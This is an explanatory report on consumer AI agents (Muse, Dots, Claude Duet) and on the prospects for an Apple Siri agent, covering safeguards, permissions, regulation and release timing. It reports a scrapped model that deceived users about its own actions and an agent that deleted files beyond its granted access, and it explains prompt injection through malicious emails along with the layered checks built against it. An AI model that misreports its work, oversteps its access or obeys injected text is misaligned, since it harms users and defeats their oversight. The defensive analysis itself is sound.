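Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29, and Anthropic opened a test version of Duet on October 21. All three agents offer some version of the four capabilities reported for Siri, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement.

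| | Muse | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating apps and services | Has its own browser, fills in forms and uses connected services | Has its own cloud computer and connects to over 4,000 apps | Works across the apps the user connects |
| Keeping track of goals | Turns a goal into a plan and pursues it | Works toward the user's goals and learns from feedback | Watches connected apps and sends a morning brief |
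| Working out next steps | Plans the work and makes unprompted suggestions | Does work before the user asks for it | Judges what needs the user and what can wait |
| Carrying out long tasks alone | Continues after the user closes the app | Can work around the clock | Continues when the user steps away |
| Where people use it | iPhone, Android, web and WhatsApp | ChatGPT, text messages, Slack and Teams | iPhone, Android and web |
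| When it asks for approval | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | Depends on what the user lets it do alone; purchases need approval | Before it acts on the user's behalf |

These descriptions cover what each agent should do but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic says that Duet checks with the user before acting, but also that a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable, approves its actions. The user therefore probably doesn't see every step.

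The Straits Times reports that Google overhauled its Tasks agent in the week of November 16, and that Tasks and Grok Bot can also make phone calls for the user. A call might help with the refund for the shoes if the shop ignored emails.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example very close to that refund. An agent notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is an illustration and not a test result, but it shows that OpenAI is already selling the kind of help that commentators imagined for Siri.

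Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer briefly tried OpenAI's Dots agent on real work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), his agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped with an insurance form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton called the agent highly capable.

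Muse and Dots run on computers in the cloud, so they can keep working while the phone is off. iOS doesn't let one app control another, so Muse can't press buttons in a shop's iPhone app, but it can open the shop's website in its own browser in the cloud. Apple could let its own agent control other apps directly.

Websites can also refuse agents. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Siri should face fewer refusals in apps that declare actions, because their developers have chosen to give it access. With computer use, Siri could face the same refusals as other agents.

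### How many people use them

The best usage figures are for Muse. The app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). The estimate, published on October 21, comes from the research firm Sensor Tower.

Sensor Tower also estimated that 30% of Muse's new users in the US were still using the app a week later, which may well be a good rate for a new app. If that rate applied to all 10.2 million downloads, about 3 million people would have stayed for at least a week, though some of them will have left since.

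Meta also advertised Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that the app accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. Some of the downloads therefore reflect the campaign more than demand for agents.

Interest lasted into November. On November 19, Muse was second among free apps in Apple's App Store, behind TikTok, and The Straits Times reported that it had held that position for a long time. ChatGPT and Claude were both in the top five, but people use those apps for much more than agents, so their ranks are weak evidence of interest in Dots or Duet.

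Dots and Duet probably have far fewer users than Muse, which is free for most purposes. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) described Duet as available only to paying subscribers on a waitlist, though Anthropic has since widened the test. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its expensive Pro plan because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, Dots needs a lot of computing power (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). On December 2, after making the models more efficient, OpenAI added Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost.

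### Documented mishaps

In one well-known mishap, the agent OpenClaw, which is not one of the five, deleted files from a Meta employee's Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios. The employee, Summer Yue, described the incident on X, and her description went viral. Axios does not report how OpenClaw's developers responded or what Yue had asked the agent to do, so it is unclear whether the agent misinterpreted an instruction or failed to follow one. By this account, the agent evidently had access to more than her email.

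Muse also had early safety mishaps, according to an article in The Straits Times. Meta's list of safeguards shows which errors the company expected. For example, Muse asks the user to confirm before it sends an email or buys something, and the user can tell it to forget specific facts.

On September 28, a day before it introduced Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped an unreleased model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), however, describes the model as delayed. Dots runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users want.

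Deception of this kind would be especially damaging in a standing task. If an agent falsely reports that it has emailed the shop, the user may wait another two weeks for a reply, when an accurate report of the failure would have let them write the email themselves.

Individual stories show what can go wrong but not how often. If a million people each gave an agent 20 tasks a month, and it made a serious mistake in one task in 100,000, there would be about 200 serious mistakes a month. That would be enough for frequent news stories, although each user would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of suffering a serious mistake in a given month. With 100 million users, there would be about 20,000 a month. Apple would be releasing its agent to a large number of iPhone owners at once, so it would need a very low error rate to avoid regular bad publicity.

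### Financial accounts

Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has warned people not to give AI agents their financial account logins, The Straits Times reported.

The makers have tried to reduce this risk by hiding passwords from the model. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and Duet handles logins in a similar way. Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. Hiding passwords makes it harder for an agent to reveal one by mistake or because someone has tricked it, but it doesn't fully answer Chia's concern, because an agent signed in to a bank account may be able to move money without knowing the password.

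Limiting what the agent can spend helps more. The payment service Link creates a single-use card number for each purchase Muse makes through it. A mistake can then cost the user the price of one purchase, whereas giving the agent a bank login could expose the whole balance.

The agent doesn't need access to the bank to check on the refund for the shoes. It could look for the bank's email about an incoming payment, or ask the user on March 14 whether the $80 has arrived.

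### Prompt injection

An agent can make mistakes even when it interprets the user's request correctly, because it also reads text written by other people. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions in a web page, message or file as if they came from the user. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it can't always tell them apart.

Handling the refund exposes an agent to this risk because the agent has to read incoming mail, and anyone can email the user. A fraudster could pose as the shop and include text meant for the agent instead of the user.

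How much harm a misled agent can cause depends on what it can access and do. An agent that can read mail but can't contact anyone may give the user a false summary, and one that can browse the web but has no access to private data has little to leak. If an agent has access to messages, the web and payments, a single misleading email could cause it to give a false summary, leak private information and spend the user's money, perhaps while the user is asleep.

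Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore add a separate check after the agent decides to act and before it does so. Muse's check, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same cloud computer and allows each internet request, blocks it or passes it to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before an agent acts. Duet has a classifier that looks for sensitive information in every message, and Anthropic paid an outside firm to try to break into the system.

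Suppose an agent obeys one malicious message in 100, and a separate check misses one bad action in 20. If the two failures were independent, only one message in 2,000 would succeed. They may not be independent, since an email that convincingly imitates a shop might mislead both the agent and the check. The check works best when it follows a fixed rule that no email can change, such as requiring the user's approval before any money goes to a new account.

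### What Apple's safety requirements would mean for the refund

Apple's November job advertisement mentions these risks. According to the passage in The Straits Times, agents that run code, use credentials and act for a user "need strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency". Apple did not explain how it would provide them, but the refund suggests what each would involve.

**The permission model** would set out what the agent may do about the refund, and for how long. Its rules might look like this:

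| What the agent might do | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Read emails from the shop | Allow until the money arrives |
| Read the rest of the mailbox | Block |
| Send a reminder after March 14 | Allow one, then ask |
| Accept store credit | Block, and tell the user about the offer |
| Give the shop new bank details | Ask every time |

Muse users can already let it read email without letting it send any, and they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. iOS permissions are usually broader. An iPhone owner can decide whether an app may see their contacts, for example, but has no standard way to allow access only until a refund arrives.

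The sandbox would enforce limits even if the model ignored them. The agent might write a short program to compare the shop's promise with the amount the bank reports. Apple could run that program in a sandbox where it can read only two emails. Even if one email contained a malicious instruction, the program couldn't open the photo library or contact an unknown website. In Yue's case, a sandbox that contained only her email would have kept the agent away from her other files.

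But to get the refund, the agent has to write to the shop, so the sandbox must allow the message. The sandbox can't detect that a message accepts store credit instead of a refund. Only the permission model or the user can prevent that mistake.

**Transparency** would let the user see what the agent has read, what it has sent and what it will do next. Muse keeps a full record of its past and planned actions. For the refund, an entry might read, "March 15: no payment found. Reminder to the shop ready for approval." If the agent had counted from the wrong date, the user could notice the mistake before the agent sent the reminder.

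Ordinary software should keep this record, not the language model. A model that gives a false account of its work, as OpenAI's scrapped model did, could also write a false log. The mail app can record directly whether it sent a message.

### How often an agent should ask

Requiring more approvals does not always make an agent safer. Suppose the refund takes 30 actions over two weeks, mostly mailbox searches. An agent that asked before each one would interrupt the user about twice a day. With ten standing tasks, it would ask about 20 times a day, and many people would start approving requests without reading them.

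Meta's executives made this point to Axios. Muse therefore asks the user about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorised. Dots users can set their own rules for what their agent does without asking.

Rules made in advance can save the user time, but only if they cover what happens. For example, the user might allow the agent to accept any refund of at least $74, the price minus postage. If the shop offers $74 on condition that the user gives up a right to complain later, the offer meets the rule, and the agent might accept it even though the user would have wanted to see that condition.

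The agent could sensibly search, compare and draft freely, but ask for approval before doing anything that costs money or is hard to undo. The user would then see perhaps two or three requests during the refund. This relies on the agent recognising which actions are serious, and Apple researchers found in 2024 that language models were unreliable on the subtler cases. Building confirmations into declared actions would avoid part of the problem.

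### New Mac permissions in macOS 27.3

Apple is already changing the rules for other companies' agents on the Mac, where apps can control one another with the user's permission.

Hale (2026), in *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers*, reported that in early October Apple announced limits on Full Disk Access, a permission that gives an app access to almost all of the user's files. Backup programs need this permission because they copy the whole disk. Bergmann (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2*, notes that agents such as Muse now use it too, to search documents, mail, messages and photos.

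On November 16 Apple told developers that it would also split a setting called Device Control and Data Access, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). In macOS 27.2, this single switch lets an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes 9to5Mac's explanation of the two settings that replace it:

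- **Accessibility** is for assistive technologies, such as software that helps people with disabilities use a Mac. Developers have to go through a separate process to use it.
- **System and App Protection Override** is for other apps that control apps or automate tasks. The user can choose which apps the tool may access, for example Mail but not Messages.

The beta also shows users new warnings to reconsider before giving an outside agent control. ChatGPT users now need 14 steps to turn on computer use, up from four, according to The Straits Times.

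Apple was still working on these rules on December 4, when Pandey (2026) reported in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that the newest beta adds Private Folders, which lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. Apple has therefore kept the tighter approach in later betas, but added a less drastic option for agents that need only some of the user's files. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still needs all 14 steps, and Apple could change the number again before it releases macOS 27.3.

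### Protecting users or slowing competitors

Apple presents the changes as protection for its customers. Bergmann infers that Apple fears many people don't know how much they expose with one click on "Allow". That concern is reasonable, since someone who wants an agent to find one invoice may not realise that the same switch lets it record the screen. Ternus made a similar point on his November earnings call. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes the change as a response to the risks of agents.

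The Straits Times reported that some AI companies and users believe Apple is trying to slow its competitors. Schwarzenbach also finds the timing suspicious, because Apple is making access harder for other agents while it builds its own.

Extra steps can make many people give up. If 5% of users gave up at each step, about 81% would finish a process with four steps (0.95^4) and only 49% would finish one with 14 (0.95^14). The real drop might be smaller, since people who have already decided to use an agent may be more patient. But even if only a tenth of its new users gave up, a company that makes agents would have good reason to object to the extra steps.

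Both explanations could be true, but safety justifies some of the changes better than others. A user who gives an agent access to Mail but not Messages limits the damage it can do, even long after forgetting the warning, and Private Folders does the same for files. Safety is a weaker reason for requiring 14 steps. The steps may make people stop and think, but they discourage careful users as well as careless ones, and completing them adds no protection beyond the settings themselves.

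How Apple treats its own agent will be better evidence of its motives. If a Siri agent has to request the same permissions, with the same warnings, as rival agents, the safety argument will look strong. If it has full control by default, rivals will have a much better case. Apple could reply that it knows its own agent's safeguards and can't check everyone else's, but that argument would favour Apple in any market where it controls the operating system.

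The US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 over conduct of this kind, including blocking other companies' access to features and hardware. The suit predates these changes and concerns smartphones, so it doesn't directly cover Mac permissions. A similar policy on the iPhone would be closer to what the suit covers.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give other companies free and effective access to the features of its designated operating systems that its own services use. Apple may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission designated iOS in 2023 and iPadOS in 2024. Neither decision covered macOS, so Apple has more freedom to set rules for agents on the Mac than on the iPhone. If Apple let Siri operate other iPhone apps, Meta and OpenAI could ask for the same access in the EU. Apple would then have to grant the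 access, justify its refusal as a security measure, or withhold the agent from the EU, as it has done so far with Siri AI on the iPhone.

### Whether Apple is too late

Chawake argued in November that Apple's agent may arrive too late because its rivals are moving so fast. If the agent came out in September 2027, Muse would have been available for a year and Dots for almost as long. Both build up information about their users over time. Someone whose agent has stored their usual shops, their shoe size and their friends' allergies would have to give Siri the same information, unless Apple found a way to import it.

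The rivals are also reaching more people. Dots took about two months to move from OpenAI's Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan, and it is now available in the European Economic Area, where iPhone owners still can't use Siri AI. Meta is preparing Muse support for its AI glasses. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. If that works, Meta can keep Muse free until Apple responds.

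Apple's main advantage is control of the iPhone. Siri comes with the phone, so users don't have to download anything or connect each service by hand. Apple can let an agent use the actions that apps declare, read the contents of the screen as a list and start work when an email arrives. Outside agents can match some of this by connecting directly to the user's mail service, but they can't operate the other apps on the phone.

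Arriving later could also save Apple money and help it avoid mistakes. Computing costs have fallen enough for OpenAI to offer Dots to more subscribers, and Apple has watched rivals learn when users want to be asked for approval. Apple benefits from these lessons only if it acts on them before its rivals do.

Trust is a less certain advantage. Apple says in its advertisement that the agent will work "privately", and Private Cloud Compute gives it a way to make that promise credible. Some people who would never give Meta their messages might accept an agent from Apple. But millions of people have downloaded Muse despite any worries about Meta. Meta also plans to release a version by the end of 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key, and says that even it won't be able to read the data. If Meta keeps that promise, Apple's privacy advantage will be smaller by fall 2027 than it is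 now.

The usage figures suggest that many people want to try an agent, which makes a long delay risky for Apple, but they are much weaker evidence that people have settled on one. About 70% of Muse's new users in the US had stopped using it after a week, and those people may be willing to try another agent in 2027. The remaining 30% matter more to the "too late" argument, because Muse will have a year of information about their preferences and accounts. The number of them who still use it next summer will be a better guide to Apple's chances than the number of downloads in its first 40 days.

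## How earlier Siri dates turned out and what they say about fall 2027

Reports have linked the planned agent to three dates, and Apple has committed to none of them. Gurman wrote on November 8 that Siri could become more like an agent "as early as next year", which could mean any time from January 2027. On November 19 Bloomberg reported that Apple had considered introducing the agent "as soon as the end of next year". Both phrases give only the earliest possible date. The third date, fall 2027, is when Apple would normally release iOS 28.

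September 2027 is a fairly safe guess for iOS 28 itself, since Apple released the previous two yearly updates in mid-September. But Apple can release an operating system on time without some of the features people expect, as when it released iOS 18 in September 2024 without the personalised Siri it had shown that June.

### The new schedule for iOS 28

Under Ternus, Apple has given its engineers more time to write and explore features early in the development of iOS 28 and macOS 28. MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO Ternus adjusts iOS 28, macOS 28 development timelines* (2026), based on Gurman's newsletter, reports that Apple splits each year's work into three stages. In each stage, engineers normally spend four weeks writing features and four on "convergence", when they combine the features into one system. In the first stage for iOS 28, they had six weeks to write and explore features and two for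 convergence.

Employees reportedly welcomed the change because it gave them more time to develop and test ideas before Apple chose which to keep. Apple was due to start choosing on November 9, at the beginning of the second stage. mobiFlip expects Apple to settle iOS 28's features by the end of 2026. Nobody has reported whether the agent is among them.

iOS 27 came out on September 14, eight weeks before November 9. If the other two stages also last eight weeks each, without a break, they will end around January 4 and March 1, 2027, the second about 14 weeks before a preview in early June. Engineers would probably have written most of the planned features before anyone hired through the November job advertisement had settled in.

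More time to explore suits a project like the agent. Before Apple commits to the feature, engineers could find out whether Siri can wake itself to check on a refund. But the agent also needs a lot of convergence, because it depends on many other parts of the system. For example, the Siri team might build a timer that starts the agent on March 14 while the Mail team changes how Mail searches messages. Each change might work on its own, but engineers might discover only during convergence that the agent can no longer find the shop's email.

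In *Apple's iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up*, Blake (2026) cautions that Apple has not confirmed the change and that Gurman described it only for the first stage. The change does not show that Apple will test the software less overall, or that any particular feature will reach users. In another article, MacDailyNews connected the new schedule with Apple's AI plans. AppleInsider's *Apple's iOS 28 schedule shift helps engineers get more creative* (2026) presents it as a broader experiment in how Apple develops its operating systems. The change applies to all kinds of features, so it is weak evidence about the agent.

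Ternus also wants to loosen Apple's spring and autumn schedule and release products when they are ready, according to MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 29. If he applies this to Siri, an agent that missed September 2027 would not have to wait for iOS 29. That would partly address Chawake's argument that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind its rivals.

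### The delays to the personalised Siri

On June 10, 2024, Apple showed a Siri that could use personal information, understand what was on the screen and take actions in apps. In one demonstration, a presenter asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in her email. Apple released these three abilities to the public 27 months later, as part of Siri AI.

| Date given in | Given by | Expected release | Result |
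|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple | Over the following year | About 15 months late |
| Early 2025 | Press reports | iOS 18.4, in April 2025 | About 17 months late |
| March 2025 | Apple | "In the coming year", which Apple later said meant 2026 | On time |
| January 2026 | Bloomberg | iOS 26.4, in spring 2026 | About six months late |
| June 2026 | Apple | Fall 2026 | On time |

Apple met the date it gave in March 2025, "in the coming year," partly because it was so vague. Many people would have understood it to mean by March 2026, and on that reading Siri was six months late.

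In March 2025, Apple said only that the features were taking longer than it had thought. That June, Federighi said in interviews that Apple had been working on two designs for Siri. The simpler one worked, but not reliably enough to release, so Apple switched to the other. He also said that Apple would not announce another date until it was ready to give the features to testers.

Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave journalists a similar explanation in June 2026. Apple "tore" Siri "to the ground" and rebuilt it, according to *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026). Both executives blamed the old design. Their accounts are plausible, but they also suit Apple because they present the delay as necessary to make a better product.

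The new design did not end the delays immediately. Feedbagel's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU for iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*, a collection of news summaries, includes a report that Apple moved major Siri upgrades from iOS 26.4 to later versions, including iOS 26.5 and iOS 27, because of problems in testing. Apple had promised only that the upgrades would arrive in 2026.

If the executives are right, the planned agent should avoid some of these problems because it would build on the new Siri. But it would also need things that Siri AI lacks, such as a way to store a goal for two weeks and permission to act while the user is asleep. These additions could work in a demonstration but not reliably enough for millions of people, as happened with the features Apple showed in 2024.

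Apple never included the 2024 features in a beta of iOS 18. But developers could try Siri AI on the day Apple introduced it, as MacRumors reported, and Apple released it three months later. If developers can test the agent in June 2027, that would therefore be much better evidence of a fall release than a demonstration on stage.

### How accurate Bloomberg's reports on iOS 27 were

Bloomberg is also the main source for the planned agent, so its earlier reports on Siri are worth checking. The Shortcut's *Apple is reportedly turning Siri into an AI chatbot with iOS 27* summarises Bloomberg's January 2026 report. Bloomberg then published *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* in March 2026 and *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* in May 2026.

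| Reported | Claim | What Apple did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Siri becomes a chatbot in iOS 27, with a preview in June and a release in the fall | Previewed Siri AI on June 8 and released it on September 14 | Right |
| January | The chatbot uses personal information and works with Apple's apps | Gave Siri AI access to messages, emails and photos, and let it act in apps | Right |
| January | Apple uses Google's Gemini technology | Used Gemini models in training | Right |
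| January | The features promised in 2024 arrive earlier, in iOS 26.4 | Released them with iOS 27 | Wrong date |
| March | Siri in iOS 27 opens to other companies' assistants | Still offered only ChatGPT in mid-September | Not at launch |
| May | Siri gets a new interface and a chatbot-style app, announced on June 8 | Introduced both | Right |

Bloomberg was right about the main features and the release of the chatbot. Its biggest mistake was the date of an intermediate upgrade. In January it described one upgrade in spring and another in fall, but Apple released them together.

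The March report is probably the most useful comparison for the agent. Apple did not offer rival assistants in Siri when iOS 27 came out, but a developer then found private interfaces in the software that could support them. Bloomberg's sources therefore seem to have described real work that did not reach users when expected. Gurman could likewise be right that Apple is working on the agent, and iOS 28 could still arrive without it.

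Some of the correct predictions were harder to make than others. Bloomberg published the May article 11 days before Apple's announcement, after seeing information about the new design. The January report came about five months before the preview, closer to the seven months between Gurman's November newsletter and a preview in June 2027.

The January report was also more specific, giving the chatbot's codename (Campos), the version of the Apple model it would use and a list of apps, including Mail, Photos and Music. The accounts of Gurman's November newsletter give codenames for iOS 28 ("Bell") and macOS 28 ("Poppy") but none for the agent. Rechsteiner adds that Apple might not pursue the plan. The agent therefore seems to be at an earlier stage than the chatbot was in January, and its date is less certain.

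The table has too few claims to support a percentage score for Gurman or Bloomberg. Four of the six were right, but listing each app separately could raise that share. The same people may also have told Bloomberg about several of these items, so the claims can't be treated as independent.

### What the record can and cannot predict

The five dates for the personalised Siri mostly concern one project, and the delays had related causes. They are therefore much weaker evidence of how well Apple keeps to a schedule than dates from five separate projects would be.

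One project is weak evidence of how often Apple is late with major changes to Siri. Suppose a reader starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one late project, the estimated chance that the next one is late is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 67%, but the 95% range for the true rate is 16% to 99%. If the reader counts Siri AI as a separate project that arrived on time, the estimate falls to 50% and the range becomes 9% to 91%.

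Conditions have also changed since Apple planned the personalised Siri. Tim Cook was in charge then, Rockwell had not yet taken over Siri, and Apple has since replaced the design it was using. Ternus wants faster progress, which could lead Apple to release the agent sooner or announce it too early. Rockwell might also leave in 2027, and a new leader could change the plan.

Apple has been more reliable about dates only weeks away. *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reports that when Apple announced the release date of iOS 27 on September 9, it promised Siri AI in five more languages in October. Apple kept that promise. A date Apple announces a few weeks ahead, for software people are already testing, deserves more trust than a report about the following year.

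Apple had announced the Siri features it delayed. It has not announced the agent and could drop it without missing a public date. Apple's record is therefore a reason for caution about fall 2027, but it isn't enough to calculate a reliable probability.

### Where the agent could launch

Even if Apple releases the agent in fall 2027, many iPhone owners may have to wait longer. Apple could launch the agent as an English-only beta, as Gizmodo reports it did with Siri AI, particularly if Apple has to test how well the agent understands emails and websites in each language.

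**European Union.** Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU, but Apple offers it there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that this is the second such delay and that Apple has given no date for its end. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) also describes the delay as open-ended, while *Apple delays Siri AI rollout on iOS and iPadOS in EU* (dig.watch) notes that Apple was still talking to the European Commission. The previous delay was fairly short. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch.

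Apple says the dispute is about how to release Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". An agent could make the dispute harder to settle, because rival assistants with the same access might send messages and spend money while the user was away. An agreement on Siri AI might therefore not cover the agent.

European Mac owners could get the agent before European iPhone owners, especially if Apple builds it for the Mac first, as Schwarzenbach suspects. Schwuchow guessed that the agent won't reach the EU before 2028, partly because no rival agents were available there. OpenAI has since made Dots available in the European Economic Area, which weakens that part of his argument, but the dispute over Siri AI remains.

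Gizchina reported in November that Apple planned to launch Apple Intelligence in mainland China in December with iOS 27.3, but without Siri AI. The Chinese version uses a model that Apple trained with help from Alibaba, and local rules limit what Apple can offer. A source on the social network Weibo said that Apple must finish Siri's basic functions there before it moves to the full version. Apple's executives are reportedly not hopeful about launching Siri AI in China soon, so an agent that depends on it is unlikely to arrive there in fall 2027.
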